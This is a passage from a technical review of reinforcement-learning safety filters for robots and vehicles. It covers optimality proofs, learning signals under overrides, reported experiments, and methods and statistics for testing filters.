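| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Behind the filter | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |

Adding the filter only at deployment lowered the score of a policy trained without it by 10%. Training behind the filter recovered most of that loss, but training with a simple penalty for violations did almost as well. These two scores differed by less than four points, while scores varied by about 14 points across training runs and starting positions. On a real drone, out of a maximum of 375, the policy scored 264 with the filter added only at deployment, 312 when trained behind the filter, and 316 when trained with the penalty.

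Training behind the filter more clearly improved safety during training. The simulated drone broke its limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% without a filter or penalty. But the resulting policy depended on the filter, and its score fell sharply when the filter was removed.

### Why an exact filter costs nothing in final performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a policy trained behind an exact filter can do as well as the best safe policy. They treat the filter as part of the environment. The task policy proposes an action a, the environment executes the filter's output F(s, a), and the reward depends on the executed action. Apart from technical conditions, they assume that:

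- the filter always executes a safe action and never changes a safe proposal
- the filter, the dynamics and the reward stay the same over time, and the reward is bounded
- every training episode starts in the safe set.

The first assumption describes the exact least-restrictive filter, under which an action counts as safe if the system is certain to remain in the safe set afterward.

The proof, which is in the extended version of the paper, compares two equations. Let W(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s on, with later rewards discounted by γ. For a policy behind the filter,

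W(s) = max over all proposals a of [ r(s, F(s, a)) + γ × expected W(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows F(s, a). For a policy that may choose only safe actions,

W(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected W(s′) ].

The filter outputs only safe actions, and it executes any safe action the policy proposes. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same executed actions, and the two equations are the same. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both cases. A policy within ε of the best reward behind the filter is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's reward, as long as it runs through that filter.

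The proof doesn't depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so hard switching reduces long-run task performance no more than a minimal correction does. By the theorem, an algorithm known to converge on ordinary problems of this kind will also converge behind the filter, provided that conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold. The theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes.

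Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. They trained a fallback policy and a safety value by reinforcement learning and built two filters from them. One relied on the learned value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill.

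The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than either unfiltered baseline. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the baselines' final reward. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test optimality directly, because nobody knows the best possible safe reward for these tasks.

### What changes when the filter is learned

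The same proof idea applies to an inexact filter, as long as the filter stays fixed. The maximum is then over all the actions the filter can execute, both those it passes and the replacements it uses. Training can do no better than the best policy restricted to these actions.

Needless interventions remove good actions from the set, and training can't restore them. The cart with a fixed trigger margin of 4.06 m can't park closer than 4.06 m to the wall, so if its task is to park 1 m away, every task policy trained behind this filter will fail.

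When a filter misses interventions, it allows unsafe actions. The learner can then adopt some policies that lead to failure, and one of them may earn the most if the task reward doesn't penalize failure. *FAITH* uses the optimality theorem but notes that the theorem gives no guarantee for a learned filter. Its simulated humanoid, which had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, reached a safety rate of 99.95% and earned 97% of the reward it earned without a filter.

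With hysteresis, the executed action also depends on the stored variable q, so the task policy needs q as an input. A safety critic that keeps learning changes the task policy's environment, which violates the assumption that the filter stays fixed. *FAITH* limits this problem by freezing the filter during each update of the task policy.

### Why overridden actions teach the policy so little

Even if a good policy exists behind the filter, the learning algorithm may not find it. Many algorithms train a *task critic*, which estimates the total reward that follows a proposed action. They then shift the policy's proposals in the direction that increases this estimate, but hard switching can make the estimate flat.

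Suppose the cart is 9.19 m from the wall, moving at 8.2 m/s, and the task rewards speed. The exact filter passes accelerations up to about −0.17 m/s² and replaces anything higher with full braking. A proposal of −0.2 m/s² would slow the cart by only 0.02 m/s in the next step, while any proposal between −0.17 and +2 m/s² slows it by 0.4 m/s. The policy would therefore do better to propose −0.2. But if it currently proposes +1, then +0.9 and +1.1 produce the same result, so trying nearby proposals doesn't reveal which direction is better.

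Random exploration can find the better action, but only if the proposals vary widely enough. If they vary around +1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, only about one in 20,000 falls below −0.17. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes enough exploration.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect "action aliasing". The paper analyses filters that execute the safe action closest to the proposal. All unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions lead to the same point on that boundary, so the task critic is flat along the line. The critic can still distinguish proposals that differ parallel to the boundary. Hard switching loses those differences too, because the fallback's action doesn't depend on the proposal.

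A builder can also treat the filter as part of the policy and differentiate the executed action with respect to the proposed one. This derivative is zero whenever a hard switch overrides the proposal. If the filter instead projects an unsafe proposal onto the safe set, the derivative is zero in the direction perpendicular to the set's boundary.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two treatments on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3, whose policy outputs a single action for each state, treating the filter as part of the environment often worked better, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. One reason is that an imperfect task critic may still have a small gradient where the exact critic's gradient would be zero, whereas the derivative through the filter is always zero there. With A2C, which samples actions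 at random and learns only a value for each state, the two treatments produce identical updates.

### Storing the executed action and penalizing overrides

Some algorithms can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, so they can store the executed action instead of the proposed one. The task critic then learns correctly that braking slowed the cart, but it has no data on what happens after the policy proposes full throttle and may overestimate the result. Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own choices, such as PPO, have to store the proposed action.

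A more common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the task reward:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)².

For the cart above, the penalty is 36w for a proposal of +2 and 25w for a proposal of +1. The task critic's gradient now points towards braking, and the penalty disappears once the filter passes the proposal. A constant penalty for every override would give the critic no gradient among the overridden proposals.

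In principle, the squared penalty doesn't lower the best achievable reward, because the policy can avoid it by proposing exactly what the filter would execute. But a policy that explores at random near the boundary keeps being penalized and may learn to stay too far from it. In the drone experiment, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 lowered the score from 214.1 to 202.4, but also cut the rate of change of the commands from 7.5 to 3.0. The more heavily penalized policy scored just as well without the filter, though it then violated the limits.

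With hard switching, the penalty can also push the task policy in the wrong direction. For example, the vehicle heading for a post has to steer at least 0.4 to either side, and its fallback steers hard right (+1). If the task policy proposes −0.3, the penalty pulls the proposal towards +1, even though −0.4 is safe and much closer. A penalty based on the distance to the nearest safe action avoids this, but the filter then has to find that action during training.

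Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties helped A2C greatly on the pendulum and quadrotor, slightly on the energy system, and not at all in the navigation task. Staying safe and doing the task require similar actions on the pendulum and quadrotor, but in the navigation task the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles. When they put the filter inside the policy, they trained a second critic to estimate future penalties. With TD3, using either this critic or a simpler loss term made the approach perform at least as well as a penalized filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

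A policy can learn well with hard replacement. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compared three ways of keeping a policy's actions safe on a pendulum and a quadrotor, and replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Both tasks required holding a system near its equilibrium, so the replacement action rarely worked against the task.

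### AutoSafe's learning experiments

The third remedy is to keep some of the proposal in the executed action. AutoSafe, the blending method of Cao and colleagues, executes a weighted average of the proposed and fallback actions. If the fallback's weight is λ, a small change in the proposal changes the executed action by (1 − λ) times as much, so the learning signal disappears completely only when λ reaches 1. At λ = 0.9, the executed action changes by a tenth as much as the proposal. The variance of the exploration noise falls to 1% of its original value, which makes accidental violations near the boundary less likely.

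Cao and colleagues tested how a conflict between the two policies affects learning. A cart had to balance a pole and move to a target position, while the fallback always steered it towards 0. They set the target at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m and compared AutoSafe with a hard switch that used the same kind of fallback and safety measure.

With the target at 0.1 or 0.2 m, the hard switch intervened less and less for about 20,000 steps, then stopped improving. At about the same time, the task critic's error rose sharply and performance worsened. AutoSafe kept reducing the fallback's weight for all three targets. It also learned a sharper transition as the conflict grew, so the task policy stayed in control until closer to the boundary.

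Cao and colleagues conclude that frequent overrides caused the critic's errors and stalled learning. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but AutoSafe also intervenes earlier and reduces exploration noise near the boundary. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences from the effect of preserving the gradient.

They also compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Higher rewards are better, including for glucose control, where all rewards are negative.

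| Task | Reward, hard switch | Reward, AutoSafe | Violations, hard switch | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 384.5 ± 127.9 | 477.7 ± 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose control | −124.0 ± 4.1 | −131.2 ± 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 ± 10.7 | 740.8 ± 27.2 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1880.5 ± 461.8 | 2015.2 ± 757.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

AutoSafe did far better than the hard switch on the quadrotor and was more consistent on the cart-pole. The hard switch did slightly better at glucose control, and the difference for the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between runs. On the quadrotor, the same learning algorithm without a filter scored only 0.6, so overrides can't be the only reason this task was hard to learn.

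AutoSafe also trained its task policy on a physical cart-pole in three runs, and the fallback's weight in the blend fell over time. AutoSafe's fallback comes from a model of the dynamics, so none of these experiments shows how well blending works when the fallback and safety value are also learned.

### Robots that compete behind learned filters

*Turning Safety into Competence* trains competing robots behind a learned filter. In its main experiment, two simulated Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

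The method, called S2C, first trains a safety critic and a fallback against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policies against each other and against earlier versions of themselves, with the filter always active. This filter corrects unsafe proposals where it can, so it preserves more of what the task policies propose than a hard switch does.

Every such game has a value, the average result each side can guarantee against any opponent. A policy's *exploitability* is how far its average result can fall below that value against its worst-case opponent, and a policy is "minimally exploitable" when this gap is as small as possible. In a symmetric game scored by wins minus losses, the value is zero, so a policy with zero exploitability breaks even at worst.

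The paper extends the optimality theorem to such games. Suppose both players have exact filters and neither can do better by changing the policy behind its filter. Then neither can do better by switching to any other safe policy, because an exact filter would let that policy act unchanged. The result covers only opponents that also play safely, and the paper leaves imperfect filters as an open problem.

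The experiments compared S2C with four other training methods, each tested without a filter and with S2C's filter added at deployment. Arrows show the effect of adding the filter. In the second game, the robots had different roles, attacker and defender.

| Training method | Wins, symmetric game | Safe episodes, symmetric game | Wins, attack and defence | Safe episodes, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
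| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |
| S2C, trained behind the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

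Adding the filter at deployment usually made the other policies safer but did little to raise their win rates in the symmetric game. In the attack-and-defence game, three of the four won less often with the filter than without it. The researchers observed that these policies repeatedly proposed unsafe actions in some states, which triggered frequent interventions. The game results are stronger evidence than the drone experiment for training behind a learned filter, because all the filtered policies used the same filter and S2C's advantage was much larger than the variation between training runs.

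In symmetric games against S2C, the strongest opponent in the tournament had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, this gap was between 54 and 75 points. These gaps are lower bounds on exploitability, because no opponent had trained specifically to beat the finished policies.

On a real field against a human, the S2C robot reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks and held the human off in 7 of 10 defences. The best of the other methods succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences. With ten trials per role, these differences are too small to rank the two methods.

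### Whether training finds the safety critic's mistakes

A task policy can exploit errors in its own filter, which is a different problem from an opponent exploiting a policy's weaknesses. Suppose the cart earns a reward for reaching a sensor 1 m from the wall as quickly as possible, and the episode ends there. With the real brakes, the cart can pass the sensor at up to 2.8 m/s and still stop in time, but the critic from the simulator with 5 m/s² brakes accepts 3.2 m/s.

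Training a policy behind that filter favors using the extra speed, and because the episode ends at the sensor, the resulting collision never occurs in training. At deployment, the cart would hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The trained policy would always pass the sensor at speeds where the critic is wrong, which a random policy would seldom do.

Researchers have described this risk more clearly than they have measured it. *RECREG* (2026), which trains the task policy and fallback together, warns that if the filter wrongly passes unsafe actions early in training, the task policy "may get stuck proposing high-reward but unsafe actions". It changes the task policy's learning rule to prevent this, but the warning is a reason for the design, not an experimental result. The gap in training data that Nakamura and colleagues point out makes errors likely for the task policy's actions, but it doesn't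 show that training leads a task policy toward those errors.

Oh and colleagues attribute the violations under their value-based filter to approximation error. It is also unclear here whether the task policy learned to favour the unsafe actions that the critic missed, because an imperfect critic would let some through either way.

Other results suggest that training with the filter can improve safety. In the attack-and-defence game, S2C stayed safe in 87.9% of episodes, compared with at most 76.6% for policies that used the same filter only at deployment. In the quadcopter experiment by Tonkens and colleagues, the controller trained together with the value function was also much safer than a standard one. But S2C lost the game if it committed a violation, so its task policy had a strong incentive to avoid the filter's mistakes. The cart's policy lacks that incentive because its reward stops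 at the sensor.

None of these studies reports a direct test of whether training leads the task policy to states where the critic overestimates safety. A researcher would need to freeze the filter, save the task policy at several stages of training, run the fallback from states that each version visits, and compare the lowest l on each run with the value the critic predicted. If the overestimates grew as the task policy improved, and grew more than for a policy trained without the filter, training would be having this effect.

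A builder can still make exploitation less likely by continuing episodes long enough for a failure to occur and penalizing the task policy for it. Updating the safety critic on the task policy's experience also helps, because a simulated crash then corrects the overestimate of safety that allowed it. *FAITH* updates its critic this way, and sometimes gives the fallback control during training so that the critic also has data on what happens after a takeover.

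## Testing a finished filter

When a filtered system fails, the critic may have been wrong, the fallback may have been too weak, or the task policy may have exploited a mismatch between the two. Testing only the complete system doesn't separate these causes, so it makes sense to test the fallback first, then the whole filter with several task policies, and then repeat both tests with worse sensing, longer delays and changed dynamics.

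### The fallback alone

The fallback has to succeed from the states in which it takes over. To test this, the tester runs the complete filter in simulation, saves the state at every takeover, and restarts from each saved state with only the fallback in control. Random states from the safe set are a poor substitute because most are far from the set's boundary and easy to recover from.

Daneshmand and colleagues ran this test on three simulated robots. On the four-legged Ant, the recovery policy survived 91.3% of the takeovers that their own task policy caused. The same recovery policy survived only 70.4% of the takeovers caused by a task policy trained without one component of their method. A fallback therefore needs retesting when the task policy changes. On the other two robots, survival rates with the two task policies differed by less than half a percentage point. Each figure covers thousands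 of takeovers but only one training run.

They also recommend a screening test that takes little compute before any task training. The tester runs each candidate fallback from states near the intended trigger that would otherwise end in a fall, and measures how often it prevents the fall. On a simulated two-legged walker, this rate predicted how well a fallback worked in the full system, but its training reward did not.

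If the fallback fails from a takeover state, restarting it a few steps earlier helps find the cause. When the cart uses the critic from the simulator with 5 m/s² brakes, its fallback fails from every takeover at 8 m/s but succeeds if it starts two steps earlier. The filter triggers too late, and a larger margin would fix this. A fallback that also fails from the earlier states probably needs retraining.

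### The whole filter with several task policies

The whole filter's results can also depend on the task policy. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested filters with two task policies on a simulated robot that had to pull out a block. One filter cut failures from 41% to 28% with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only from 44% to 38% with a policy trained by imitation. It also overrode twice as many of the imitation policy's actions.

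The tested task policies should include the intended one, a differently trained one, a random one and one that seeks failure. Suppose the cart's filter uses the same faulty critic with a margin of 0.4 m. Every task policy that stays below 4 m/s is safe behind this filter, however long the test runs, but a policy that coasts towards the wall at 8 m/s crashes every time.

The tester can build an attacker by freezing the filter and training a policy with reinforcement learning to minimize l in the simulator. A simpler attacker needs no training. At each step, it proposes the action with the lowest Q that the filter still passes. This attacker keeps the system near the learned boundary, but it doesn't search for the places where the critic is most wrong. An attacker that never causes a failure may just be badly trained, so the tester should check that it can cause failures in a filter with a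 known fault, such as a trigger margin that is far too small.

### Sensing, delay and dynamics

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how much sensing errors weaken a filter for robot arms. The task policies turn camera images and a written instruction into half-second sequences of movements. The filter runs the proposed sequence in an exact copy of the simulator. If that sequence would push other objects, press too hard or tilt a carried object too far, the filter simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy and, if none is safe, two fallback motions.

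With exact object positions, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks. Bolla then added random errors to the positions of objects that the robot wasn't touching. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the gain in one set of tasks and 34% in another.

The median position error poorly predicted how much the errors would reduce the filter's safety benefit. A network that read positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm on these objects, but one reading in ten was off by 3.4 mm or more, and errors were larger on the objects being handled. The filter improved safety by 6.5 points less with this network than with Gaussian noise of similar median size. Testers should therefore replay the real sensor's errors instead of adding artificial noise.

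Changes to the dynamics can affect a filter more than position errors do. In one set of tasks, when a safe alternative existed, the filter chose it 64% to 69% of the time with a 10% friction error, compared with 82% of the time with a 9.4 mm position error.

To measure how much delay the filter tolerates, the tester can add delay one control step at a time until failures appear, then compare the result with the real machine's delay. The tester also needs to retest the fallback each time conditions change, because worn brakes or late commands weaken both the fallback and the check that triggers it.

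### What to record

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Failures | Runs in which l falls below zero, as a share of all runs |
| Missed interventions | Passed actions after which the fallback fails, as a share of all proposed actions with that outcome |
| Needless interventions | Overridden actions after which the system could still have avoided failure, as a share of all proposed actions with that outcome |
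| Time under the fallback | Steps under the fallback, as a share of all steps |
| Switches per second | Changes of control in either direction, divided by running time |
| Task success | Runs that complete the task without a failure, as a share of all runs |
| Timeouts | Runs that neither fail nor finish within the time limit, as a share of all runs |

Failure, success and timeout rates add up to 100%, and Cao and Bansal report all three. Leaving out timeouts can make a filter look better than it is. In Agile But Safe, most of the prevented collisions became timeouts rather than successes. A low failure count can also mean that the robot hardly moves. Daneshmand and colleagues saw this on one simulated robot whose task policy had collapsed during training, and they warn against treating its few falls as evidence of safety.

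A missed intervention does not always lead to a failure, because the task policy may steer to safety by itself even when the fallback could no longer have helped. Counting missed interventions therefore reveals faults that do not show up in the failure count.

Classification errors were a poor guide to how often the filtered aircraft of Givens and colleagues would collide, and an even poorer guide to how often a simulated race car would crash. Wang and colleagues compared seven approximate value functions with an exact one, using 100 filtered runs for each. The car crashed in 27% of runs with a function that classified unsafe states as safe at a rate of 2.4%, but in only 14% with another whose rate was 8.5%.

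Needless caution was just as hard to predict. A learned function wrongly classified 37% of safe states as unsafe, but the car using it passed an average of 90 gates along the track without crashing, compared with 80 gates when it used the exact function.

### Telling a needless intervention from a necessary one

After an override, a log shows what the fallback did but not what would have happened without it. A simulator that can save and restore its state can supply the missing outcome. At each override, the tester proceeds as follows:

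1. Restore the state just before the override, execute the task action for one step, and then let the fallback take over. If the fallback avoids failure, the override was needless.
2. If it fails, restore the state again, repeat the task action and try other ways to recover, such as a different fallback or a planner. If one of them works, the action was safe in principle, but this filter had to override it because its own fallback couldn't have rescued the system.
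3. If nothing works, count the override as necessary for now.

Running step 1 on the actions the filter passed finds the interventions it missed. In every case, the task policy must give up control after one step, because if it kept control and crashed two seconds later, the crash wouldn't show that its first action was unsafe.

The last step is weak because a failed search doesn't prove that no recovery exists. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses a similar procedure, called a "reset oracle", which labels a state irreversible if none of its recovery routines can return the robot to its starting conditions. The paper describes the result as a lower bound on irreversibility, but the count can also be too high because the routines may miss a recovery that exists. In a filter test, missing a recovery makes a needless intervention look necessary.

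The restored state may also differ from the original. Shaik and Venkataraman rely on exact restoring in several simulators, including ManiSkill3, but Bolla reports that it failed in ManiSkill3 and one other benchmark. The tester can check this by running the same actions twice from one saved state and comparing the results. The saved state must include the filter's memory, such as the hysteresis variable q or the last few camera images. If the dynamics are random, each branch needs several runs. A branch that stops too soon can miss a later failure. The results also depend on how accurately the simulator models physics.

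The same branches can test whether the critic distinguishes between actions. Bolla trained five critics on simulated outcomes and measured how often each rated a random unsafe case as more dangerous than a random safe one (50% is chance). Across all states, they scored 78% to 86%. A sixth critic, trained without the action as an input, also scored 86%. Among actions proposed in the same state, the five critics scored only 55% to 56%. A critic like these five may work as a state trigger but has little value as an action trigger. Few of the training states had both safe and unsafe actions, so better data might help.

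A tester can't restore a real robot's state but can run matched pairs, with and without the filter, from the same starting position. In 200 simulated pairs from one set of tasks, Bolla's filter made 50 unsafe runs safe and 3 safe runs unsafe. In the cruise-control tests of *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, three filters each made more than 1,100 unsafe episodes safe and no safe episodes unsafe. Those filters read the exact simulator state, so the result excludes sensing errors. Matched pairs show whether the filter helped over a whole run, but not which of its overrides were necessary.

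### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a filter completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is

(1 − p)^300.

The probability of a clean record is 5% when the failure rate p is 0.99%. At 95% confidence, the clean record therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. Ten clean runs on a real robot rule out only rates above 26%, and it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

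*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) and Wang and colleagues give the general rule for k failures in N runs. The upper limit is the per-run failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to 1.6%.

The limit holds only for new runs drawn the same way as the tested ones. Both works draw starting states from the learned safe set, and tests on these states can miss even the cart's certain crash when it coasts at 8 m/s. With the faulty critic, full braking fails from only 0.9% of the states in that set, for distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 10 m/s. A test of 300 random states from the set would find no failures about 7% of the time, and usually only a few.

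*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* reports that, with motion capture, the hand dropped objects 16 times without the filter and 4 times with it. If the filter made no difference and both conditions had the same number of independent trials, each of the 20 drops would be equally likely to occur in either condition. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be 0.012.

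Both conditions used the same 1,200 goals. If the unfiltered hand had attempted twice as many, even a one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.15. But the trials weren't independent, because the hand attempted 50 goals in a row with the same object and orientation. If drops tended to come in pairs, the evidence would be closer to 8 independent drops against 2, which gives 0.11. The filter reduced drops for all four objects, but with only four, the probability that all would change in the same direction by chance is 0.125. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.012 suggests.

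### How many safe actions a latent state forces a filter to refuse

A filter has to treat an action the same way in two situations that share a latent state, such as the full and the empty bottle, even if the action is safe in only one of them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many needless interventions this causes.

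Two recorded latent states are almost never identical, so similar latent states and actions are grouped into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a cell holds 40 safe actions and one unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the unsafe action only by refusing the 40 safe ones too. Across all cells, such a filter must refuse at least this share of safe actions if it is to allow no unsafe action in the data. It achieves this minimum by refusing exactly the cells that contain an unsafe action.

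The test system is a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. A block stands in a random place and appears only in the camera images. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it refuses them. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that would follow.

They compared three designs:

- The **planner latent** comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
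- The **jointly trained latent** comes from the same kind of world model, with predicting the safety label added to its training.
- The **safety latent** comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The planner continues to use the original world model.

One study trained a classifier of the same size for each latent and used a conformal threshold meant to let through 2% of unsafe actions. It also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

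| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions allowed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions allowed when the block was the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters met the 2% target, but the filter on the planner latent couldn't detect the block and let through 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of it. This barely showed in the average because walls caused most of the danger. A tester should therefore count missed interventions separately for each kind of hazard.

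The overlap ranked the safety latent correctly, but it isn't a lower limit for the trained filters, which can make different decisions within a cell. The filter on the safety latent refused only 16% of safe actions despite an overlap of about 45%. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the safety latent, it fell to 37% with twice as many groups of latent states and rose to between 52% and 54% with half as many.

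The same classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions even when it received the exact state, including the block's position. Missing information can't explain those refusals, so the classifier itself must have caused many of them, and probably some of the refusals on the planner latent too.

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes, 109 of which had a reachable goal. The first two columns are shares of those 109, and the last two are shares of all 150.

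| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter and touched walls far less often. It still touched walls more often than with the other two latents, partly because the filters using those latents often stopped the ball. The planner runs with the safety latent also used a different classifier, trained together with the encoder, so they don't isolate the effect of the latent.

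Mootz and colleagues cover needless interventions better than most studies do, because they simulated braking after every recorded action to check whether the action was safe. They also report failures, goals reached and episodes that stopped short. They tested the fallback separately in 2,500 runs, and the ball was always at rest after braking and touched nothing later. But these runs didn't start from the states where the planner caused a takeover. They tested only one planner and no attacker, and didn't vary delay, sensor noise or dynamics. They set the thresholds using random actions, so the 2% target doesn't carry over to the planner's actions. They report how many episodes involved braking, but not the share of time under the fallback or the switching rate.

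### A humanoid that switches on a learned critic

Li tested six filters on the Unitree G1 humanoid, using a camera, a LiDAR or both. Each combination of sensors had two versions of the action trigger. The *present-state check* passes the proposed command if

Q(z, a_task) ≥ margin.

The *one-step lookahead* uses a world model to predict the next latent state z′ and passes the command if

max over a of Q(z′, a) ≥ margin.

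With exact values, the two checks agree unless the robot is already too close to an obstacle, so any other disagreement comes from errors in the critic or the world model.

In simulation, the robot had to walk to a goal past up to two bins. On the real robot, Li used ten fixed arrangements with one bin close to the direct path. The real-robot results below come from tests after fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations.

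| Sensors and check | Success, simulation | Collisions, simulation | Time under fallback, simulation | Successes, real robot | Collisions, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% | 49% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| LiDAR, present state | 79% | 20% | 37% | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| LiDAR, lookahead | 75% | 23% | 45% | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Camera, present state | 72% | 30% | 23% | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
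| Camera, lookahead | 74% | 27% | 19% | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Both, present state | 79% | 18% | 29% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both, lookahead | 82% | 19% | 32% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The results don't show that either check is better. In simulation, the lookahead did slightly better with the camera and slightly worse with the LiDAR, but no success or collision rate changed by more than four percentage points. Li doesn't state the number of simulated trials, but with 100 per filter, chance alone would typically produce differences of about six points in the success rate. On the real robot, the two checks never differed by more than one run in ten, before or after fine-tuning.

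The filters clearly reduced collisions on the real robot, from ten in ten runs to one in ten with the LiDAR. But one collision in ten independent runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 39%. The simulation figures are also inconsistent. A successful run has no collision by definition, so the success and collision rates should total at most 100%, but they add up to 104% without a filter and 102% for the camera with the present-state check.

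Counting only collisions also misses failures as the filter defines them. The safety value is defined so that coming within 1 m of an obstacle is a failure, but the robot's closest approach averaged between 0.69 and 0.84 m in simulation with the filters, and between 0.49 and 0.68 m on the real robot after fine-tuning. Many runs without a collision must therefore have entered the failure set.

Li tested the complete filter, compared sensors and moved from simulation to hardware. That move changed sensing, delay and dynamics together, and Li didn't vary them separately. Delay is worth testing on its own because the hardware filter averages its latent state over the last ten frames, which are about 0.3 s old on average at 15 camera images per second. Li used only one task policy, a simple controller that walks towards the goal, and reported no tests with an attacker and no tests of the fallback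 from takeover states.

The thesis reports the share of steps with an override, but not the switching rate, timeouts or missed interventions. It only partly tests for needless interventions. Without obstacles, the filtered robot walked almost the same path as the unfiltered one, but Li doesn't report how often the filter intervened in those runs.
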